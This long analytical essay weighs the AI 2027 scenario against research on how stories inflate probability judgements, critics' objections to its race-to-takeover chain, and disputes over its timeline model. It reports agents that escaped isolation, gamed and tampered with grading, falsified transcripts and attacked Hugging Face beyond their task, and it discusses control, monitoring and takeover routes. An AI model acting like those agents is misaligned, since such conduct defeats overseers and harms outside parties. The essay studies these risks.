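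The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested a scenario exercise on political experts and described the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Econlib (2006), consultants sell the technique as a cure for overconfidence, and it has clients imagine a wider range of futures and build a complete story for each. Tetlock's experts worked through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy. Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

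The people most affected were subject specialists who were also "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded forecasters who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but this time the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd hypotheticals. Knowledgeable, open-minded readers of *AI 2027* may therefore be less protected against overestimating its likelihood than one would expect.

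The 158% total is clearer evidence of inflation than the Polish invasion. Canada can have only one future, so no fact about Canada could justify the extra 58 points. But the exercise differed importantly from reading *AI 2027*. Tetlock's experts explored many branches and gave each a higher probability, while a reader of *AI 2027* follows a single story to a fork. That reader may raise one probability and leave the others unchanged, or may forget the others altogether. Tetlock saw signs of such forgetting in his experts, for whom "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

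### What people mean by "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, argued that many people who choose the feminist bank teller haven't made a mistake. In ordinary speech "probable" can mean plausible, believable or well supported by the evidence. If the question about Linda concerns mathematical probability, the sketch of her is irrelevant, because logic alone shows that she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the sketch relevant. If "probable" means "plausible", the feminist bank teller is a good answer.

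Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. To show how they had understood the word "probability", the students then explained it as if to someone who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. The sample is small, and the students paraphrased the word after answering, so some may have described the answer they had already given. But the result is a good reason to interpret remarks about *AI 2027* carefully. A reader who calls the scenario "very plausible" may mean that it is coherent and has no obvious mistakes, and may still give it a 1% chance.

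The wording of the question also affects the error rate. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's health surveys, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the researchers asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made the error. The rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individuals helps people see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the main reason is that people can only read "how many" as a question about numbers.

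Their explanation can't account for every such error, because people make similar ones when nobody mentions probability. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could never come up unless the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, which looked more like the die because it had more green.

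Hertwig also objected to the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. If people read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way, they are right to give it a larger number than "bank tellers". In his own test, with 30 students in each group, the average estimate for 1,000 women like Linda was 132 "bank tellers" and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists". The average was only 125 for the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

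Kahneman and Hertwig then designed three experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, and each judged only one version of it. Hertwig expected the phrase "and are" to remove the conjunction error, and Kahneman expected the error to remain. With "and are", people made the error in the first experiment, where they also judged an unrelated item, and in the third, where they ranked and judged five items. In the second, where they judged nothing else, the error disappeared with "and are" but remained with plain "and". The results gave each man some support, and they still disagreed at the end.

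Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited online. They published their plan in advance and left out the unrelated items, as in the second experiment.

| Experiment | Unrelated items | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
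|---|---|---|---|---|
| First joint experiment | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second joint experiment | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third joint experiment | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Replication of 2021 | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

(The last three columns give the average estimate out of 100.)

In the replication, people estimated that there were about twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers, and the wording made no difference. This counts against the ambiguity of "and" as the main explanation, at least for Linda. But the same participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and estimated how many people like him are Republicans, or Republicans and artists. Their estimates were slightly lower for the combined description, as they should be. Mellers and colleagues had also found no effect for James in their first experiment, though they found some in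 the later two. They suspected that any effect would be smaller for James because people thought artists were only somewhat more common than Republicans among men like him, whereas they thought feminists were far more common than bank tellers among women like Linda.

So a detailed description doesn't always inflate an estimate. The error seems most likely when an unlikely claim is attached to something that closely fits the reader's expectations. *AI 2027* arguably has this structure. Most readers find it easy to believe that rival governments spy on each other and that a company hides bad news, and the same story contains an AI that kills nearly everyone. So Marcus's comparison is reasonable, though it is still a guess about how readers see the story.

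### Correction or inflation

The consultants whose technique Tetlock tested hold nearly the opposite view from Marcus. They think people are too confident in the one future they expect and give too little weight to futures they have never pictured, so a detailed story corrects an existing error. Tversky and Kahneman partly agreed, writing that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they thought it highly misleading to use scenarios as the main way of assessing probabilities.

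One of their own experiments fits the consultants' view rather well. They asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked others about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. People who saw only the letter pattern most likely didn't think of words such as "walking". An example would have raised their estimates and probably made them more accurate.

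The same could be true of the forecasters in Istanbul. The 0.47% average for an invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break may have been too high, or the 0.14% average for a break alone may have been too low because that group hadn't thought of Poland. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people overestimate representative events "and/or" underestimate less representative ones. Someone who has never considered how people might lose control of AI, and who learns of a workable route from *AI 2027*, has a good reason to raise the probability of that outcome. But they would still be wrong to give the scenario's specific path a higher probability than the outcome.

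Asking readers for their probabilities before and after the story, over a complete list of outcomes, would catch some inflation. In this invented example, both readers start from the same estimates:

| Outcome by 2040 | Before reading | Reader A afterwards | Reader B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | 5% | 10% | 10% |
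| Powerful AI exists and people broadly keep control | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| No AI that powerful exists | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 125% |

Reader B has inflated at least one probability, as Tetlock's experts did. Reader A's figures are consistent but could still be wrong, and the rise from 5% to 15% could be a correction or an overreaction.

An experiment could separate the effect of vividness from that of the arguments by randomly assigning people different texts. Some would read the scenario, some would read the same facts and arguments without a plot, and others would read an equally vivid story in which AI progress stalls. If the plain arguments changed people's estimates as much as the scenario did, vividness would explain little of the change. If readers of each story moved towards its ending much more than the matching arguments would have moved them, the storytelling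 would be responsible. The researchers could also add ornamental details to some copies, such as the weather on the day of the vote. These details should not change the probability of losing control, so any rise they caused in readers' estimates would be inflation.

The best way to test whether the scenario corrects readers' estimates or inflates them is to have all the participants also forecast events due within a year or two, such as the release of particular AI systems or new limits on chip exports. Correction would be more likely if the scenario's readers forecast these events more accurately than the other participants, and inflation if they did worse. The results wouldn't settle the probability of extinction, since a person can forecast chip exports well and still be wrong about extinction.

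Tetlock compared his experts' forecasts with events and found that the scenarios had made the forecasts worse. This supports the view that scenarios inflate probability estimates, but Canada is an awkward test case because it didn't break up. An exercise that makes every upheaval seem more likely will worsen forecasts about a country that stays whole, but it might have improved forecasts about the Soviet Union in 1988. A fair test would need many cases, including some in which the upheaval happened.

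## Which steps of the race story critics dispute

In *AI 2027*, five causal links connect a coding breakthrough to human extinction. Automated coding makes AI research much faster, and one project gains a decisive lead. A close rival makes slowing down seem too risky. Nobody corrects the AI's misalignment, and the AI can defeat human defences. If one of these links fails, the catastrophe may never happen, or it may come later or take another form.

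### Coding automation leads to rapid AI research

In the scenario, the progress multiplier climbs from 4 to about 50 within six months of the superhuman coder's arrival. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay also published in April 2025, they expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They note that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but they aren't sure how much progress the extra papers bring. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, which today's systems depend on. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take a slowly growing share of AI research, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself.

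The AI 2027 team calls this the key disagreement in the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team does not object to the word "gradual", since its model contains no sudden jumps and a continuous curve can still be very steep. The two sides disagree about how steep the curve will be.

The scenario's numbers for this stage come from the takeoff forecast. Taylor Lunt, a programmer, objects in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that they are guesses based only on intuition. The forecasters estimated how long people would need, without AI help, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They gave a 15% chance to no gap, 25% to a two-year gap and 30% to each of two kinds of five-year gap. The next gap, to a superintelligent AI researcher, would take people 19 years, which a 25-fold speed-up shortens to about nine months. With a 2.5-fold speed-up,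 it would take more than seven years. Lunt doesn't claim to know the right number, and allows that the first gap could take no time or centuries. His objection therefore removes much of the support for a one-year takeoff, but it doesn't support a slow one.

Lunt also expects slow progress because he thinks language models are good at recall and step-by-step logic but bad at the unconscious search that produces good jokes and scientific ideas. He blames their design. GPT-3 had 96 layers of processing for each piece of text it produced, and Lunt says it then lost its working memory and kept only the text. This overstates the limit, because the model can use some stored internal results from earlier processing, and a model that writes out its reasoning can go through far more than 96 processing steps. Lunt accepts that written reasoning helps, but thinks it is a poor substitute for a design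 with lasting memory.

Lunt expects broad agreement by the end of 2027 that language models are reaching a plateau, and he expects that AI won't be meaningfully improving itself or outperforming most coders by then. Much of this could come true without surprising the AI 2027 team. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from later in 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. They meant AI that can learn, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans.

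Mohamed El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement in any AI, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed an "intelligence explosion". In experiments, the gains had been small and had levelled off after a cycle or two. He added that progress was getting more expensive. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

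The first part described the record fairly, but it hardly counts against *AI 2027*. Good was writing about machines that already surpass people at designing machines, and none existed in 2025. *AI 2027* also puts the most rapid progress in 2027, which implies no explosion by November 2025.

The cost argument has other problems. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi also presents a smooth line of "observed" progress as evidence that no acceleration has occurred, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a standard scaling law, so it would have looked smooth whatever AI was contributing to research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, as long as more contributors work in parallel or build on shared results.

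A better test is to estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, better AI adds research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms make better AI. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

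return to research × research effort added by better AI × capability added by better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated the last quantity at 6.5. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

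They tested this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching 15% a point would have required roughly a ninefold gain. The 16-point rise also means that the plateau Lunt predicts had not appeared on this index, though he distrusts benchmarks.

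Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion that AI was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But 9% is an average, and they think the effect of each point has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also assumes fixed computing power, but AI companies keep buying more.

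The companies' own figures for automation are more dramatic. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's report that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent. The amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 in late August.

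These numbers make Lunt's estimate that AI improved his own programming by less than 25% look low as a guide to AI companies in 2026. But the numbers measure code and spending, which can grow much faster than useful discoveries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes AI that helps with research from a lasting, mostly autonomous cycle of improvement.

METR tested discovery more directly by giving six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made far faster to train. The Decoder reported that the agents contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots picking apples, to capture the common complaint that AI finds only the low-hanging fruit.

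An acceleration can also stop because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model. If AI cuts the computing power for one of them to almost zero, training still needs about half as much as before, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. AI might also become superhuman at improving algorithms, where computers can check the results, while remaining weaker at politics or biology.

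If rapid research fails for reasons like these, the most likely effect is delay. AI would keep improving, but at closer to the pace of human research, which would leave more time to notice and fix problems. Only a permanent plateau would prevent the catastrophe, and Lunt doesn't claim there will be one. He expects AI to become a major problem eventually and thinks the later date doesn't change what people should do about safety.

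### One project gains a decisive lead

In July 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, and how much that matters depends on the speed of research. At 50 times the normal speed, OpenBrain makes about 100 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, compared with three months' worth at 1.5 times. Reasons to doubt the acceleration are therefore also reasons to doubt that a narrow lead would become decisive.

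Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raises an objection in *My response to AI 2027* that applies even if progress is fast. He thinks the scenario gives the leading AI "godlike" powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay about where they were. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's own forecast of cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, because people with technology that advanced should also be much harder to overpower. He thinks how far the leader gets ahead depends partly on policy, so he favours spreading AI capabilities widely enough to keep a balance of power.

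AI 2027 partly answers Buterin's objection, because in the scenario China's powerful AI is also misaligned and sides with the American one. A second strong AI protects people only if it is on their side, so the objection is strongest against a story with one runaway project and weaker where every leading developer makes the same mistake in training.

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether a lead in AI development would quickly turn into real-world power. They found that most of about 50 uses of AI to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, still relied on decades-old statistical methods. An AI tool for detecting sepsis in hospitals missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep adopting AI slowly and carefully wherever mistakes have serious consequences, however fast AI methods improve.

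The AI Futures Project replied that the most eager users set the pace, and that its story depends mainly on AI companies, the government and the armed forces. It cited surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The reply is convincing for AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own models, but less so elsewhere, because asking a chatbot for medical advice doesn't give it control of a hospital. The team also admits that industry presents more barriers, and the takeover in its story relies on a million new robots a month.

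Without a decisive lead, several AIs of similar strength would coexist. That could prevent a takeover if some of them reliably defended people. If none did, people could still lose control, perhaps through a bargain among the AIs or a slow handover. The lack of a decisive lead is therefore more certain to change how people might lose control than to prevent it.

### A close rival makes slowing down seem too costly

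American companies race because they believe a large lead over China would make the United States safer, and Buterin disputes this. If one dominant AI is the main danger, winning also removes anyone who could resist that AI when it goes wrong. He thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

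This gives both governments a reason to prefer a joint slowdown, but neither has a good reason to stop alone, because a government that expects its rival to continue faces the same danger whether it races or not. The committee in *AI 2027* is in that position when it decides. Buterin also expects military bodies, which he considers the main source of risk, to press for exemptions from any treaty.

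The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, doesn't regard the race as inevitable. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay from the group that called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe its central idea as a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade of work on alignment. The proposal offers a possible way out of the race, but it is a recommendation and gives little indication of how likely the two governments are to agree.

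Lunt predicts that hardly any of the scenario's political events will have happened by the end of 2027. He expects that no one will have stolen model weights and that no government committee will have real power to pause AI. If he is right, the scenario's vote won't happen, but the race won't slow down, because no committee will have the power to choose caution.

Progress may also slow without anyone choosing to fall behind in a race. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Either kind of slowdown would delay the catastrophe and might prevent it, depending on what researchers achieve in the extra time.

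### Misalignment goes uncorrected

El Louadi says that nobody has observed "autonomous strategic awareness" or misalignment that is both lethal and intractable. He argues that today's models flatter their users, which looks like too much deference, not a cold pursuit of power. He also says that ordinary techniques have cut catastrophic failure rates by orders of magnitude.

Other critics of *AI 2027* are less reassuring on this point. Lunt expects that people will still have no idea how to align AI safely at the end of 2027. In a joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that alignment is unsolved and that AIs will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. But Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on control, which means limiting what an AI can do even if it has bad goals. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for weaker systems but expects such limits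 to fail as AIs become superhuman.

An incident in July 2026 is relevant to both disputes. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

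OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. Many had tasks that a fault in the benchmark made impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could generate the hidden strings. They then wrongly concluded that the scorer might check their transcripts, which would reveal their method. One agent began to organise hundreds of others, which tried to replace the target programs, alter the logs and tamper with the grading.

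About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although they recognised that this was outside their task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Some also found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked contained small falsifications like this.

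After this incident, it is hard to say that AI agents show no strategic awareness, at least if the phrase covers predicting what an examiner will look for, sharing out the work and hiding the evidence. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the report suggests a lasting aim like Agent-4's to gain influence and choose its successor's goals. Nobody died, and one incident can't establish that the problem is intractable. El Louadi's claim about lethal misalignment therefore still holds as a description of what people have seen, though it is little guide to more capable systems.

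The evidence on control is mixed. The agents escaped their isolation, but through software that its makers hadn't designed to keep users apart, and engineers can fix that kind of flaw. The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning in ordinary language, an advantage that OpenBrain loses when its AIs switch to neuralese. Lunt expects AIs to keep reasoning in text through 2027. But people may be unable to read all of that text, even in English. The agents' transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

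Reliable correction would prevent the catastrophe in *AI 2027*, which requires an AI that wants to take over. A few people could still use obedient AI to seize power, which is closer to El Louadi's main worry, the concentration of computing power in a handful of companies. Correction also gets harder if research accelerates, because developers have less time between models.

### The AI can defeat human defences

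Buterin doubts that Consensus-1 could wipe people out with biological weapons as cleanly as it does in the race ending, given the other technology the scenario describes. He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Immediate detection, so that infected people isolate at once, might cut it by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut the spread by a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, the average would fall to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out.

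He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. A superhuman bug-finder helps attackers while only they have it, but once developers have it too, they can remove the bugs before releasing their software. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could use a slightly weaker AI of their own to point out the manipulation. The defences needn't be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position may not risk an attack that could partly fail. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

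Buterin states three conditions for a successful defence. Local authorities outside Consensus-1's control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. In *AI 2027* the first condition has failed by 2030, and Consensus-1 would control the factories that make the defensive sensors. Buterin's objection therefore holds only if people keep control of their defences during 2028 and 2029, when the AIs still seem helpful.

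The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt AI defenders. Agents from several different models, meant to work separately, cooperated against the people testing them. But they shared an interest in beating the scorer, so their cooperation doesn't show that an AI would side with an attacker against the people it was protecting. A break-in at one company also doesn't show what would happen to defenders who had prepared for such an attack with equally capable AI.

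Strong defences would prevent the sudden extinction in *AI 2027*, but they might not prevent every disaster. Buterin says a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even for well-defended people. Defences would also offer little protection if people voluntarily handed over control.

| Link | Main objection | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coding automation leads to rapid AI research | Other parts of research become bottlenecks, and the speed-ups in the takeoff forecast are guesses | Probably delay, and prevention only if progress stops for good |
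| One project gains a decisive lead | Rivals and defenders improve too, and power spreads slowly outside AI companies | A change of form, or prevention if some strong AIs reliably protect people |
| A close rival makes slowing down seem too costly | Winning the race may be as dangerous as losing it, so rivals have a reason to agree | Delay, and prevention if researchers use the time to solve alignment |
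| Misalignment goes uncorrected | Nobody has seen lethal, intractable misalignment, and controls may work without alignment | Prevention of an AI takeover, though people could still misuse obedient AI |
| The AI can defeat human defences | Defenders would have advanced technology as well | Prevention of sudden extinction, with a long conflict or gradual loss of control still possible |

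## How the timeline model works and which errors were found in it

The published case for a superhuman coder arriving in 2027 comes from a computer simulation. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate the arrival date in two ways, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own numbers for one of them. In June 2025 titotal (2025), a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, criticized the design of both methods in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and found that parts of the code did not do what a reader would expect. Lifland checked the essay for factual errors before it appeared. In late 2025 the AI 2027 team conceded some mistakes and disputed most of his other points in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

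### Method 1: extending the time horizon

Method 1 starts from the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had estimated at 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how long the horizon will take to grow from there to the length a superhuman coder needs.

They disagree widely about that length. Nikola Jurkovic's median is 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's is 10 years. Lifland thinks an AI that could reliably complete six-month projects at an AI company would be good enough. He raises the figure to 10 years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were often new to the code, which made them slow. Jurkovic notes that those people would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes themselves, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before it could handle a 10-year project.

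The next estimate is the doubling time. METR's seven-month trend was the most robust, but its few data points from 2024 onwards gave only 3.5 months, and SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, gave 2.5. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2.5 and 9 months.

They also had to guess whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave 45% to steady exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Whether that is a sensible assumption is a large dispute of its own, but its effect on the date is easy to see from the median values. (The model counts working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000.)

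| | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 1.5 months | 10 years |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time needed if each doubling takes 10% less than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, a gap of about six doublings. Those doublings add 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

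An AI that can do the work may still be too slow or too expensive. Under the supplement's full definition, a company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic add about four months for reaching the required speed and cost. They subtract about one month because companies have better models internally than those METR can test.

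Nearly all these estimates enter the simulation as ranges. The program draws one value from each range, works out a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median forecast is the date by which half of the runs have produced a superhuman coder. The ranges are lognormal, with a long upper tail, so some runs take decades. Lifland's median for Method 1 was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

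The 15-minute starting point had no range, and titotal objected that METR's graph showed clear error bars around it. The team replied that a range would be plausible but would make little difference. The table supports the team, since a true horizon of 30 minutes would mean one fewer doubling and save at most 4.5 months. Titotal was more troubled that the 10% reduction in doubling time had no range either, because the forecast depends heavily on it.

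### How research speed-ups shorten the wait

The months in the table are months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic expect AI to speed up research before the superhuman coder arrives and so shorten the calendar time. Their simulation uses the same progress multiplier as the scenario. The multiplier starts at about 1.1 and rises to a median of 8.5 for Lifland, or 5.5 for Jurkovic, when the superhuman coder arrives.

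The multiplier speeds up only the algorithmic half of AI progress, so a value of 3 makes overall progress twice as fast as in 2024 (the average of 3 and 1 is 2). The simulation moves forward one day at a time. Each day adds a little more than a day's worth of progress, which raises the multiplier for the next day.

From about 2029, the model halves the growth rate of computing power and slows the contribution of human researchers, on the assumption that investment can't keep rising so fast. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls even this too optimistic because progress in the model remains exponential, at half the rate.

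Both methods assume no pandemic, war, government slowdown or serious supply problem, so they leave out most of the delays that Harms expects. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for these disruptions in a separate overall forecast, with medians of 2030 and 2028 respectively. They made this adjustment by judgement and published no calculation for it.

### Method 2: a benchmark and a list of gaps

Lifland gives more weight to Method 2, which starts from a METR benchmark called RE-Bench. Its tasks resemble engineering work at an AI company, such as writing a training script or making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could do well at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

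People who worked on the tasks for eight hours had a median score of 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated once an AI scored 1.5, which they thought was about the average that the best human would reach. They estimated when that would happen, then added the time an AI would need to get from benchmark tasks to everything a superhuman coder does. These are the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

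| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work on an AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
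| Do all this fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation samples from a range for each gap and then applies the research speed-ups. The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's forecasters wrote in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that they roughly agreed with the team about when AI would saturate RE-Bench, so their later date comes from the gaps, especially work without tests. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 or more times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. An AI that depends on such frequent feedback may struggle with a vague assignment.

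Most of these numbers relied little on data. To estimate the gap for work without tests, Lifland guessed three ranges, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine them, and got 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed roughly right to him. He and Jurkovic say they estimated most of the gaps much less rigorously than the growth in time horizons.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects to the whole approach on the grounds that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so when AI closes the gaps on a list, they discover more. A reply quoted there accepts the warning but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding. The last row of estimates is meant to allow for such surprises, and FutureSearch's figure is almost five times Jurkovic's.

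### The RE-Bench curve that the simulation did not use

To forecast saturation, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the best RE-Bench scores over time. On that curve, AI would reach a score of 1.5 during 2026. titotal found that the simulation didn't include this calculation. The code instead used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Jurkovic's 80% range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

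At first titotal also accused the write-up of omitting these dates. He withdrew the accusation and apologised when he learned that a table in the RE-Bench section listed them. He still thought readers would assume that the model used the curve's output.

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the forecast with its April wording, partly supports both sides. It presents the curve first, then the forecasters' ranges under a separate heading, followed by a reason for departing from the curve. But it doesn't say plainly that the simulation uses only the ranges. The team replied that readers could tell the numbers were adjusted, because one fitted curve could not have given Lifland and Jurkovic different dates. The team also agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence saying that the forecasts were "informed by but not only derived from" the curve.

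They also disagreed about whether the curve was worth fitting. Early points on an S-curve are weak evidence of where it will level off, so Lifland and Jurkovic chose the ceiling themselves, at about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out at about 0.5. The curve had almost reached that level already, which implied that AI would never saturate the benchmark. He didn't believe this either, but used it to show that the data couldn't determine the ceiling. Lifland replied that a ceiling that low made no sense because METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so an informed guess was better.

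Lifland is right that outside knowledge should rule out an absurd ceiling. But the supplement said that changing the ceiling made little difference to the forecast, which was true only for the values the forecasters had tried, all well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the forecast would never reach saturation. The team later added the words "within this range" to the claim.

He also found problems in the steps after saturation. At that point the simulation shortened the doubling time to about 3 months, partly to allow for superexponential growth, even in runs that were supposed to keep it constant. Lifland's estimate for large bodies of code also assumed a 3-month doubling time, although in the superexponential runs it would have fallen to about 1.2 months by that stage. The team agreed that it had handled the shortening badly and that the estimate might be inconsistent. It also basically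 accepted that the RE-Bench step had little point, blamed a lack of time, and removed the step from its next model.

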